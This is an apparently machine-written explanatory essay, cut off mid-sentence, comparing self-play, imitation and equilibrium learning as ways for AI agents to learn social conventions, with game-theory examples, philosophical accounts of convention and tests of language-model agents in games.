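# Learning social conventions as coordination equilibria or by imitation: what helps AI systems generalise

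## Coordination games, self-play and imitation

A convention is a shared way of acting in a recurring situation where another way would have served about as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Driving on the left would work about as well, but every driver has good reason to take the side that other drivers take. An artificial agent that joins a group has to act on the group's conventions, and it can learn them in two ways. It can copy what the members do, or it can treat their behaviour as one of several stable solutions to a coordination problem and work out which one the group has adopted. The question is whether the second way leaves the agent better prepared for partners, situations and games it has not met before.

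Driving agents can carry a traffic convention into a country where it is wrong. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a policy (the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions) that trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and still kept left when it drove in a simulated Boston. In one run illustrated in the paper, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the run, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal.

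*TerraZero* (2026) reports a more successful transfer in the other direction. A policy trained only on maps of US cities drove in Singapore about as realistically as one whose training maps included Singapore, scoring 0.747 against 0.748 on the paper's realism measure. The policy had probably learned to follow the layout of the lanes, so it could pick up the local convention from the map. Outside simulation, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, with 500 hours of US data, the British company Wayve got its driving system to perform nearly as well on American roads as in the UK. Those hours also covered adapting to road signs, turns on red and freeway merging, so the figure does not show how much data the change of side alone required.

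Few conventions are visibly marked, as traffic lanes are. An agent has a harder task when it must infer the convention from other agents' behaviour, and a very small game is enough to show why.

### The matching game

Two drivers approach each other and choose a side of the road at the same moment. Each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The row driver's score comes first in each cell.

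| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same payoff table for two people who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they choose.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If both drive on the left, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so left–left is an equilibrium. Right–right is one for the same reason. In the other two cells either driver would gain by switching. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no chance. (There is a third in which both drivers toss a fair coin. Against a coin-tosser each side earns ½ on average, so neither driver can improve, but they match only half the time.)

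Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the players do best by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium they will settle on. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on such games. He treated a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem.

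An agent that has learned to drive on the left scores 0 among people who drive on the right, even though its strategy belongs to a good equilibrium.

### Self-play and cross-play

An agent can easily end up in that position through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. When the task involves other players, self-play can fill those roles with copies of the agent or with partners that train alongside it. Training then pushes each agent towards a best response, the strategy that does best against the other players' current strategies. If every agent's strategy is a best response to the rest, training has reached an equilibrium.

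Two self-play runs on the matching game may settle on different conventions, one on the left and the other on the right. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a case of this kind, in which both runs get a perfect score of 1 but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. This failure doesn't show up in the average self-play score across runs. It does show up in cross-play, the score when agents that trained separately play together. Inter-seed cross-play pairs separate runs of the same method, which differ only in their random starting points. If half of all runs end on the left and half on the right, random pairs of runs average ½ in cross-play, while self-play still gives 1. With *m* equally likely and mutually incompatible conventions, the cross-play average is 1/*m*.

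The same split appears in more complex settings. In a simulated traffic game in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019), some runs settled on the left and others on the right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that policies trained by pure self-play can drive effectively but follow "alien" conventions that don't fit with human drivers.

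All these agents play their part in an equilibrium, or something near one, but that does not mean they represent it as an equilibrium, let alone as one of several. Self-play adjusts each agent to what its partners currently do, without ever listing the other possible equilibria.

### Why self-play works in chess and Go

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and two-player poker. In two-player zero-sum games like these, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the choice among equilibria does not matter. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, *v*. One player has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least *v*, and the other has a strategy that keeps that payoff to at most *v*, whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium strategies are the ones with these guarantees.

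Suppose two training runs on a two-player zero-sum game with value *v* end in the equilibria (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*), and *x* is then paired with *y′*. Strategy *x* secures at least *v* and *y′* concedes at most *v*, so the result is exactly *v* and neither player can improve on it, which makes the new pair an equilibrium too. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the equilibria of such games interchangeable in this sense. Lerer and Peysakhovich call conventions incompatible when combining one player's part of one equilibrium with the other players' part of another does not produce an equilibrium.

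Mistakes by the other player also have opposite effects in competitive and cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example of each in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes the human will play perfectly expects a reward of 3 but receives 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 but receives 1 when the human doesn't do their part.

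*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines an agent's "vulnerability" as its score with its training partners minus its worst score with the new players it might meet. Vulnerability is 0 for an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, but 1, the entire payoff, for an agent that has learned one side of the road in the matching game.

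However, the guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which self-play does not always reach. Garrido-Merchán points out that naive self-play can circle around an equilibrium that requires randomness, so only the average of its strategies over training converges. The guarantee also does not extend to games with three or more players, although self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker.

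### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on cooperation between agents comes from two games. One is Hanabi, in which two to five players see everyone's cards but their own. The group tries to build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank and uses one of the group's eight hint tokens, and a discard recovers a token. A third misplayed card ends the game with a score of 0.

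In Carroll and colleagues' simplified research version of Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen making onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. OvercookedV2 is a harder version in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen.

In both games, agents that train together can develop private codes. Some Hanabi agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a teammate's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scores that OvercookedV2's creators obtained with plain self-play. In one kitchen, agents averaged 172 with their training partners and 36 with agents from other runs (cross-play). In another, they averaged 154 and −55. Scores drop far less from self-play to cross-play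 for programs that recent language models write for the same kitchens.

### Three learners

Self-play alone uses no information about the group the agent will join. If the agent also has some records of how the group's members behave, it can use them in at least three ways.

Imitation learning trains a learner to reproduce recorded behaviour. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of a state *s* and an action *a*, and doesn't use payoffs. Training raises the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over these pairs, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action in that state.

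A modelling learner uses the records to predict its partners, then looks for a best response to those predictions. Carroll and colleagues built one for Overcooked by cloning a human player from recorded games, placing the clone in the simulator as part of the environment, and training a second agent by reinforcement learning to score as much as possible beside it. They then paired their agents with a different clone, trained on other games, that stood in for an unfamiliar human. The modelling learner generally did best and the self-play agents worst, while a purely cloned agent tended to fall in between.

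An equilibrium learner is given the rules and payoffs of the game. It assumes that the group has settled on some equilibrium, picks the one under which the recorded actions are most probable, and plays its own part in it. Lerer and Peysakhovich write this as maximising the same sum of log-probabilities that behavioural cloning uses, subject to the constraint that every player's policy is a best response to the others'. This constraint rules out every unstable pattern of behaviour. Listing all the equilibria is infeasible in all but small games, so a practical version has to approximate the search.

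Modelling and equilibrium learners make different assumptions about people. If a group's members make regular mistakes, their behaviour may not be an equilibrium, which is why Carroll and colleagues avoid assuming that it is. A modelling learner can adapt to the mistakes it observes, whereas an equilibrium learner will look for the nearest stable pattern and may predict better play than the group produces.

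The matching game does not distinguish the three learners, because each keeps left after seeing a few drivers keep left. A game in which the partners must do different things distinguishes them better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people lose their telephone connection, and one must ring back while the other waits. The one who rings pays for the call and scores 1, the one who waits scores 2, and both score 0 if they do the same thing. Suppose an agent knows only that its partner always waits. If it copies the partner, both wait and it scores 0, so a copying learner needs records of somebody in its own role. The modelling learner rings because it predicts that the partner will wait. The equilibrium learner also rings, because that is its role in the only pure equilibrium in which the partner waits.

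### Four kinds of new situation

Saying that an agent "generalises" can mean quite different things. In the mildest case, the game, the group and its convention stay the same, but play reaches a state that is not in the records. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one driving system that start close to the edge of the road. The behaviourally cloned version steered too little and drifted off, while the self-play version slowed down and returned to its lane. Self-play training often passes through such states, which logs of expert driving seldom contain. This benefit comes from practice in a simulator, which a modelling learner can also have, and is not evidence that either system had learned any conventions. In an unseen state, the copying learner has to extrapolate from the recorded states that look most similar. The modelling learner should respond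 to what it predicts its partners will do there, though that prediction may also be an extrapolation. The equilibrium learner should work out what the group's equilibrium prescribes.

If a new partner comes from the same group, all three learners can carry on much as before, and the modelling learner can also adjust to the partner's personal habits. A partner from another group may follow a different convention. The copying learner then needs records from that group, and the modelling learner needs a new model. The equilibrium learner should keep its set of candidate equilibria and use the partner's first moves to choose among them again.

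In a new game, the actions or the rules differ. Suppose drivers who keep right now meet on foot in a corridor. The copying learner has no records of corridors and can only act on whatever resemblance it finds to roads. The modelling learner could compute a best response if it could predict what people will do in the corridor, but its predictions are about driving. The equilibrium learner can work out that the corridor has two solutions, but it cannot choose between them because the payoffs do not favour either. It needs a further assumption, for instance that people extend a precedent from a similar game or choose whichever option stands out.

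Finally, the payoffs or the group's convention may change while the players and their possible actions stay the same. In a stag hunt, two hunters might each score 2 if both hunt stag, while anyone who hunts hare scores 1 and a lone stag hunter scores 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but it stops being one if the value of a hare rises to 3. The copying learner keeps hunting stag, as in its records, and scores 0 once its partner has switched. The modelling learner may still predict that its partner will hunt stag, but it can compare 3 with 2 and should take the hare. The equilibrium learner should take the hare and also expect its partner to do so. If the convention changes but the payoffs don't, as when a country moves its traffic from left to right, all three learners need fresh observations. The copying and modelling learners should discard their old records and train on new ones,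 while the equilibrium learner should switch to right–right as soon as that fits recent behaviour better than left–left.

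## What makes a shared behaviour a convention

Equilibrium learning assumes that a group following a convention is at some equilibrium. Lewis included this assumption in his definition of convention, along with demanding conditions on what the group's members know about their own behaviour. Later philosophers have dropped many of those conditions, and some have also dropped the link to coordination. Their disagreement matters for artificial agents because it concerns how much a newcomer must understand about a convention to take part in it.

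### Lewis's definition

Suppose that the members of a population keep meeting the same kind of situation and that their behaviour in it follows some regularity, *R*. On Lewis's 1969 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, *R* is a convention only if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to *R*.
2. Everyone expects the others to do so.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in about the same way.
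4. As long as no more than one person departs from *R*, everyone prefers that nobody does.
5. Some other regularity, *R′*, could have had the same support: if no more than one person departed from *R′*, everyone would prefer that nobody did. Nobody can follow *R* and *R′* at once.

It must also be common knowledge in the population that these conditions hold.

Where traffic keeps right, drivers keep right and expect each other to do the same. They all want to avoid collisions and hardly care which side they drive on. If all drivers but one keep right, everyone wants the last driver to keep right too, including that driver. If people had settled on keeping left instead, they would want each other to keep left in the same way. Lewis eventually allowed for occasional exceptions, so keeping right is still a convention even if one driver on a motorway is on the wrong side.

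An ordinary equilibrium does not guarantee the fourth condition, the shared preference for conformity. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are questioned separately, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess in equilibrium, but each wishes the other had kept silent. In a coordination equilibrium, no player would be better off if any one player, oneself or another, had acted differently. Left–left in the matching game is a coordination equilibrium because if either driver switches, both are worse off.

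The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that the fifth condition, which makes a convention arbitrary, is necessary. In the stag hunt, someone who hunts hare scores 1 whatever the other hunter does, and so has no preference for the other to hunt hare too. Hunting hare therefore fails the fourth condition, so hunting stag has no alternative that could be a convention and fails the fifth. Miller thinks hunting stag together could still be a convention.

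Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. It becomes common knowledge once a student mentions it aloud. Drivers can need more than the first level of this knowledge. A driver should keep right only if she expects the oncoming driver to keep right. He will do so only if he expects her to, so each needs an expectation about what the other expects. If it is common knowledge that everyone keeps right, both drivers have the expectations they need at every level.

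### How much participants must understand

Few drivers have ever thought about what other drivers believe about their beliefs. Lewis conceded that the knowledge his definition requires need only be potential, meaning that people must have evidence from which they could work out that their practice meets the definition if they "bothered to think hard enough".

A convention may not require even potential knowledge that alternatives exist. In 1975 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. Their use of words still seems as conventional as anyone else's. Burge keeps Lewis's requirement that an alternative exist, but he does not require participants to know of it. On his view, a practice is arbitrary if it arose by historical accident and its participants could have learned, with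 similar effort, an incompatible practice that served much the same purpose.

In *Imitation and conventional communication*, the philosopher Richard Moore (2012) approaches the problem through infants, who start to use words at about 14 months. Lewis held that a child who conforms without a reason is not a party to the convention. Moore considers which of Lewis's conditions people need to know to coordinate. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of builders whose language has four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam".

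A builder who calls "Slab!" has to expect that somebody will understand, so some expectation about other people is necessary. Near-universal conformity isn't necessary, since technical and antiquated words work well enough among a few people. The builder also doesn't need to know that another sound would have worked as well. Whole communities have denied that their language was arbitrary and still used it to communicate. Common knowledge would make mistakes rarer, but the builders can coordinate without it. If a helper brings a block by mistake, the builder can point at the slab and both can carry on.

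On Moore's account, a participant needs only the practical knowledge that a certain action, in a certain situation, is a way to get a certain result. A newcomer can acquire this knowledge by watching a builder call "Slab!" and look contented when a slab arrives. The practice must still solve a coordination problem, but the people who follow it need not know that it does. Moore limits the argument to conventions that solve coordination problems, and he accepts that people call other things conventions too.

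Imitation in Moore's sense involves more than behavioural cloning, because the imitator works out what the other person is trying to achieve and adopts the same means to the same end. Moore cites evidence that infants as young as 12 months do not copy an adult's odd action if some constraint forced it, and instead reach the goal in the more obvious way. Chimpanzees seem to attend to the result and then find their own method. In one study Moore describes, only one of 15 chimpanzees copied a familiar action from a trained demonstrator, and that one failed to copy a new action. Finding one's own method works for cracking nuts but not for learning words, since nobody can discover the word for a slab by experimenting with slabs.

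A behavioural clone has the opposite weakness: it copies actions without having to represent their goal. Moore gives good reason to think that newcomers can join an existing convention by imitation, but the imitators he describes already understand goals, so his argument gives less support to the claim that copying actions alone is enough.

### Conventions without a coordination problem

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, departs further from Lewis. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (2005), she describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce partly because others have acted that way before, which she calls the weight of precedent. An act reproduces an earlier one if it would have been different had the earlier one been different. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but this practice spreads because it works, so it is not a convention. People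 may follow precedent out of a desire to conform, caution or lack of imagination. They may also follow it because it is practical, as when people who live among chopstick users have chopsticks to hand.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, conventions in Millikan's sense do not require general compliance or mutual expectations, and the people who follow them may not know what they are for. The pattern needs some compliance to survive, but Millikan does not specify how much.

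The two definitions agree about driving and about bread knives, but not about much in between.

| Behaviour | Lewis | Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right | A convention | A convention, if precedent helps to sustain it |
| Following a fashion | Not a convention if people don't care how others dress | A convention, if people copy it because others wear it |
| Saying "gesundheit" after a sneeze | A convention only if people want everyone to use the same response | A convention |
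| Slicing bread with a knife | Not a convention | Not a convention |
| A rule about thank-you notes that few people observe | Not a convention, because too few conform | A convention, if some people still send notes because others did |
| Tipping over a pill bottle as a reminder to oneself | Not a convention on a literal reading, because there is no group | A convention, if the habit persists through precedent |

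The bread knife and "gesundheit" examples come from *Convention for One* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor. A knife cuts bread better than a fork, whatever other people use, so using one fails both Lewis's requirement of an equally supported alternative and Millikan's requirement of precedent. Fashion is harder to classify. Wayne Davis used it as an objection to Lewis, arguing that people do not usually care how others dress, whereas O'Connor treats it as a coordination problem whose solutions drift easily. The thank-you notes example comes from Margaret Gilbert, who defines a convention as a principle that a group has jointly accepted, whether or not its members follow it. If nobody sends notes any more, there is no pattern of behaviour for Millikan's account to classify as a convention.

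O'Connor mainly discusses conventions that one person has alone. In one example, Kate often wakes in the night and takes a pill, but cannot remember in the morning whether she did. She starts tipping the bottle over after taking the pill. O'Connor models this as a signalling game in which earlier Kate sends a signal and later Kate acts on it. Both score 1 if the later action fits what happened and 0 if it doesn't. An upright bottle could just as well have meant "taken", so the game has two equally good solutions. In another example, Tori solves a problem of dividing labour with herself by always feeding her three cats before bed and never before work.

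Andrei Marmor argued that individuals cannot have conventions with themselves, because coordination problems arise from ignorance of what others do and people are not ignorant of their own past actions. The example of the forgetful Kate is one reply. In another of O'Connor's examples, which does not depend on memory, Ryan always uses the front door of his chicken coop in winter because walking the same way keeps the snow trodden down. Lewis once raised the possibility of a population made up of "different time-slices of the same man", though O'Connor thinks he did not mean it literally.

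Kate's code has the same limitation as the private codes that Hanabi agents develop in self-play. It works when the same person leaves the signal and reads it, but a visiting nurse could not tell what the overturned bottle meant.

### The traffic light

Drivers at a junction with traffic lights act differently from one another and from one time to the next, but the way their actions depend on the light stays the same. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the concept of correlated equilibrium, which covers such cases.

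Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes scores 2 and the one who stops scores 1. Both score 0 if both stop, and −10 if both go. The game has two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver always goes and the other always gives way. It also has an equilibrium in which each driver goes with probability 2/13, independently of the other. This equilibrium treats the drivers equally, but each has an expected score of only 2/13, or about 0.15.

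Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances either way. The driver who sees green expects the other to stop, and gets 2 by going instead of 0 by stopping. The driver who sees red expects the other to go, and gets 1 by stopping instead of −10 by going. Neither gains by disobeying the light, and each averages 1½. The drivers could not reach this fair arrangement by tossing separate coins, because their choices have to be correlated.

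According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf argue that conventions are correlated equilibria of this sort. Their approach also covers conventions of property and reciprocity, where people may lack the shared preference for conformity that Lewis required.

A learner has to find out which signal the group is using. Suppose an agent has records of drivers going half the time and stopping half the time, but the records leave out the light. If two agents each copy these frequencies independently, both will go a quarter of the time and they will average −1.75. Vanderschraaf has studied learners that, unlike these agents, form hypotheses about how other players' actions depend on outside events. If the records include the light, a copying agent can learn to go on green and stop on red. It will then average 1½ among drivers who obey the light, even if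 it doesn't know why they obey it.

### Equilibrium as outcome and as representation

An agent can take part in an equilibrium without representing one. The strategies and payoffs alone determine whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, so an observer who knows both can check. To represent the arrangement as an equilibrium, a participant must have learned how its own best action depends on what the others do, and how their best actions depend on what it does. To represent it as one equilibrium among several, the participant must also recognise that another combination of strategies would be stable.

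Lewis's definition requires both the outcome and at least a potential grasp of it, while Moore and Burge allow people to take part in a convention without the grasp. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) provides strong evidence that the outcome can occur without the grasp. Its agents used model-free learning, which stores estimates of how much reward actions have brought and adjusts them gradually, much as habits form. Model-based learning uses knowledge of what actions lead to, so that the learner can plan ahead. If the result of an action loses its value, a model-based learner can change its behaviour at once, while a model-free learner has to repeat the old behaviour and experience the lower reward before it changes.

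Köster and colleagues put 24 agents in a simulated field with 685 berry plants of five colours. Each agent had its own neural network and started with no knowledge of the rules or its own tastes. It scored 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could change the colour of unripe berries, and berries ripened faster when more plants shared their colour. All the agents would therefore eat more if the whole field turned one colour, but groups with different tastes would score highest with different colours. Köster and colleagues argue that each of the five single-colour states corresponds to an equilibrium.

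When the field started entirely yellow, four groups with different favourite colours learned to leave it yellow, and they ate as much as the game allowed. A population in which every agent preferred red did not turn it red either. A longer run began with an even mix of colours and groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents. Each group at first planted its own favourite, but later the blue group, and then the yellow group, began planting red, the favourite of the largest group. These agents supported a convention against their own tastes, although they had no mechanism for reasoning explicitly about what the others expected.

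A focal point is an option that stands out, so that people choose it because they expect others to choose it. Salience affected the agents' choices even without such reasoning. With four groups of equal size, making one berry colour brighter was enough to determine which colour spread. Köster and colleagues attribute this kind of sensitivity to the way the agents' networks add up visual input.

The populations that started with mixed colours did not reach a single-colour field. Planting takes time away from eating, and once about 58 per cent of the berries shared a colour, agents left further planting to others. Köster and colleagues count these partial states as conventions too, and measure the degree of convention by comparing the actual mix of colours with the mix that would result if every agent pursued its own taste. The all-yellow field is the clearer example of an equilibrium that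 no agent represents, although the agents there only had to maintain it.

Another experiment tested whether the agents could switch conventions quickly. Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode they drew 24 players from these networks at random, with repeats. The majority taste could therefore change between episodes, but the agents did not learn to switch conventions to match it. This is consistent with habit-like learning, but the agents saw only a small area around themselves, so they may also have struggled to tell which taste was in the majority.

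### Testing a learner from outside

The useful evidence about what a learner represents comes from how it behaves when circumstances change, because its everyday habits do not settle the question. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that people may reason their way into a convention, such as driving on one side, and then follow it out of habit. A British driver keeps left without thinking, but can switch sides after leaving the ferry at Calais.

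A learner that treats a convention as an equilibrium should respond to such changes in particular ways:

- If it finds out that everyone will keep left from Monday, it should keep left on Monday.
- If new payoffs make the old convention unstable, it should expect the convention to break down, without having to lose several rounds first.
- If somebody doubles all the payoffs, it should carry on as before, because the equilibria are the same.

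A modelling learner can pass much of this test. It is easier to distinguish from an equilibrium learner when only the partner's payoffs change. Suppose that in the stag hunt, a hare's value rises from 1 to 3, but only for the partner. The records still show the partner hunting stag, so the modelling learner, which relies on them, hunts stag alone and scores 0. The equilibrium learner considers the partner's reasons, so it should expect the partner to take the hare and should take one itself, scoring 1.

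This still doesn't prove that the learner represents an equilibrium. Hare is now the partner's best choice whatever the learner does, so the learner only has to know that the partner pursues its own payoff. A more demanding test keeps the payoffs the same and changes what a player expects. Suppose the learner finds out that its partner expects it to hunt hare. The partner should then hunt hare, and so should the learner, even though the partner has not yet done anything new. To get this right, the learner has to understand how each player's choice depends on the other's.

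Researchers can run tests like these without looking inside the learner. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated learners on a task in which two rewards had swapped values. Nearly all of them did worse at first. The model-based learners recovered, while the performance of one type of model-free social learner collapsed. But that type's performance had collapsed similarly in an earlier experiment without the swap, so the change of rewards cannot be the whole explanation. The swap also tests only whether a learner responds to rewards, not whether it understands what partners expect.

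Language models pose an additional problem because they may remember how people usually play a well-known game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) addresses this with several versions of each game. One has a new cover story and new labels but the same payoffs, and another has payoffs that conflict with the familiar behaviour. The benchmark classifies a model as following the payoffs, following the familiar behaviour or mixed, according to the share of its decisions that fit the altered payoffs. Even so, the test may not distinguish between the two in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The same model plays both roles, and it may never make an offer for which following the payoffs and following the familiar behaviour would lead to different replies.

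Researchers also need to check that a learner ignores changes that should not matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) rescales all the payoffs in a game, which is like writing the same game in different units. The language models' behaviour still changed, and the effect differed sharply between models, with some moving in opposite directions. A model that reacts to altered payoffs may therefore be reacting to the size of the numbers, and a single test with new payoffs cannot rule this out.

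Observing a learner without intervening gives weaker evidence. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares the choices of language-model agents over 1,000 rounds of convention formation with two simple models of learning. One predicts an agent's choices from its own recent payoffs. The other, fictitious play, assumes that the agent forms beliefs from its partners' recent behaviour and acts on those beliefs. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices more closely for most of the run, although both models did far better than chance.

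A learner whose behaviour fits fictitious play well may still have no representation of an equilibrium. In standard fictitious play, a player works out how often the others have chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a player doesn't need to know the others' payoffs and does not reason about their reasoning. If a group of these players reaches an equilibrium in which each would lose by deviating, they stay there for good. They would follow the convention perfectly and switch if their partners' behaviour changed for long enough, but they could not predict that their partners would switch because the partners' payoffs had changed.

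Tests of an agent's behaviour can rule out some kinds of learner, but a pass is harder to interpret. An agent trained on thousands of games with different payoffs may have learned only which action goes with which payoffs. It could then pass any test that resembles its training, so the most informative tests use changes that were not in the training.

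## Why equilibrium learning might generalise better than imitation

In an equilibrium, each person's actions have to suit everyone else's. A learner that has seen part of a group's behaviour may therefore be able to work out the rest. Lerer and Peysakhovich rely on this idea, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The group plays an equilibrium, or something close to one.
2. The learner knows the game, including the payoffs.
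3. Far fewer combinations of strategies are equilibria than are possible.
4. A few observations are therefore enough to pick out the group's equilibrium, which then prescribes actions even in states that the learner has never observed.

The idea that people who share a convention are in equilibrium goes back at least to David Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that each party to a convention has reason to conform because the others do. His example was two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless they row in time.

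### What the constraint adds

Let *Dᵢ* be the recorded pairs of a state *s* and an action *a* for player *i*, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of all the other players. The equilibrium learner chooses a policy πᵢ for every player so as to

> maximise Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*), where the inner sum runs over the pairs in *Dᵢ*,
>
> subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π₋ᵢ) for every player *i*.

BR(π₋ᵢ) is the set of best responses to the other players' policies. Without the constraint, this is behavioural cloning, and the choice of action in states with no records does not affect the sum.

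The equilibrium constraint helps in those states only if it applies to them. Lerer and Peysakhovich require each policy to be a best response from every state. A weaker definition that covers only the states reached in play would allow almost any behaviour at a junction that nobody uses.

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by the most that any one player could gain by deviating. They show that cloning reduces this gain to zero if the records cover every state and the copy is perfect. If the original players never visit some states, a copy can match all their recorded behaviour exactly and still leave a player with a very large gain from deviating, which grows in proportion to the effective length of the game. This is because the deviating player can steer into a state with no records, where the copied policies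 may do anything. Cloning is much safer if each of the original players has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, but driving on the right is not dominant because it is best only when others do the same.

A better copying method would not remove the problem. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) cites a proof that cloning uses the data about as well as any method can when the learner has only recordings and cannot interact with the group. If equilibrium learning does better, the improvement must come from the learner's knowledge of the game.

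### Ten kinds of junction

Suppose a country has ten kinds of junction, such as crossroads, roundabouts and slip roads, and drivers could keep left or right at each. If all drivers do the same thing at any given kind of junction, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A newcomer sees one driver keep right at a crossroads.

First, suppose traffic flows between all ten kinds of junction, so that changing sides on the way is a nuisance. A driver scores 1 for each kind where she matches the others, and loses ½ for each pair of kinds where she keeps to different sides. If everybody keeps left at roundabouts and right at the other nine kinds, a driver who conforms scores 10 − 4½ = 5½, because roundabouts form a pair with each of the other nine. She would score 9 by keeping right everywhere, so the pattern is unstable. With an even split, she scores 10 − 12½ = −2½ by conforming and 5 by keeping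 to one side throughout. Every other mixture is unstable for the same reason. Only "all left" and "all right" are stable, so the newcomer can infer which side to keep to at all ten kinds from one observation.

Without a penalty for changing sides, each kind of junction is a separate matching game. A driver who departs from the local practice loses 1 there and gains nothing elsewhere, so all 1,024 patterns are equilibria. The newcomer, who has learned the practice only at crossroads, therefore can't use the equilibrium constraint to infer the practice at the other nine kinds of junction.

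There are also cases in between. If traffic flows among five urban kinds of junction and among five rural kinds, but never between the two groups, there are four equilibria, and the newcomer needs one observation from each group. With *m* unconnected groups, there are 2*ᵐ* equilibria, and the newcomer needs *m* observations, one from each group, to identify the right one.

In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring how much a theory rules out by the share of all possible patterns it allows, as Liang (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. That share is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 per cent, in the fully connected country and 100 per cent in the unconnected one.

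Equilibrium learning has an advantage in unobserved situations only if those situations are strategically linked to observed ones, or if the learner adds an assumption about similarity, such as that people who keep right at crossroads also keep right at roundabouts. This assumption doesn't follow from the definition of an equilibrium, and an imitator can make it too.

### A road network with strategic links

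In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) tested a related method on a game in which the players' choices did affect one another. Seven simulated drivers each chose one of four routes home, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 possible outcomes. The method was given each journey's time, distance and fuel use, but not how much the drivers cared about each. Its predictions therefore had to give the drivers no more regret than their observed behaviour did, whatever they cared about. Regret is how much a player could have gained by acting differently.

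This learner came close to its best accuracy with as few as 16 observations. A learner that just counted how often each outcome occurred overtook it only after about 10,000 observations.

Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and tested predictions of behaviour in it without any new observations. Counting outcomes requires observations of the changed game, so they compared their method with a logistic model that had no regret constraint. The table gives each method's prediction error, where lower is better. Uniform guessing had an error of about 6.8, and predicting with the true behaviour gave about 2.7.

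| Change to the game | Logistic model | Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

This is good evidence that the argument works when its assumptions hold. But the drivers' behaviour was generated from an approximate correlated equilibrium, so the group was in equilibrium by design, and real groups may not be in equilibrium.

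### People who do not play equilibria

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices by people in 2,416 games with two players and two options each. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the same kind of data scores 100 per cent, equilibrium theory scored 24 per cent.

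Two other kinds of model do better. In a level-*k* model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. In a quantal response model, people make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often. A player with options A and B chooses A with probability

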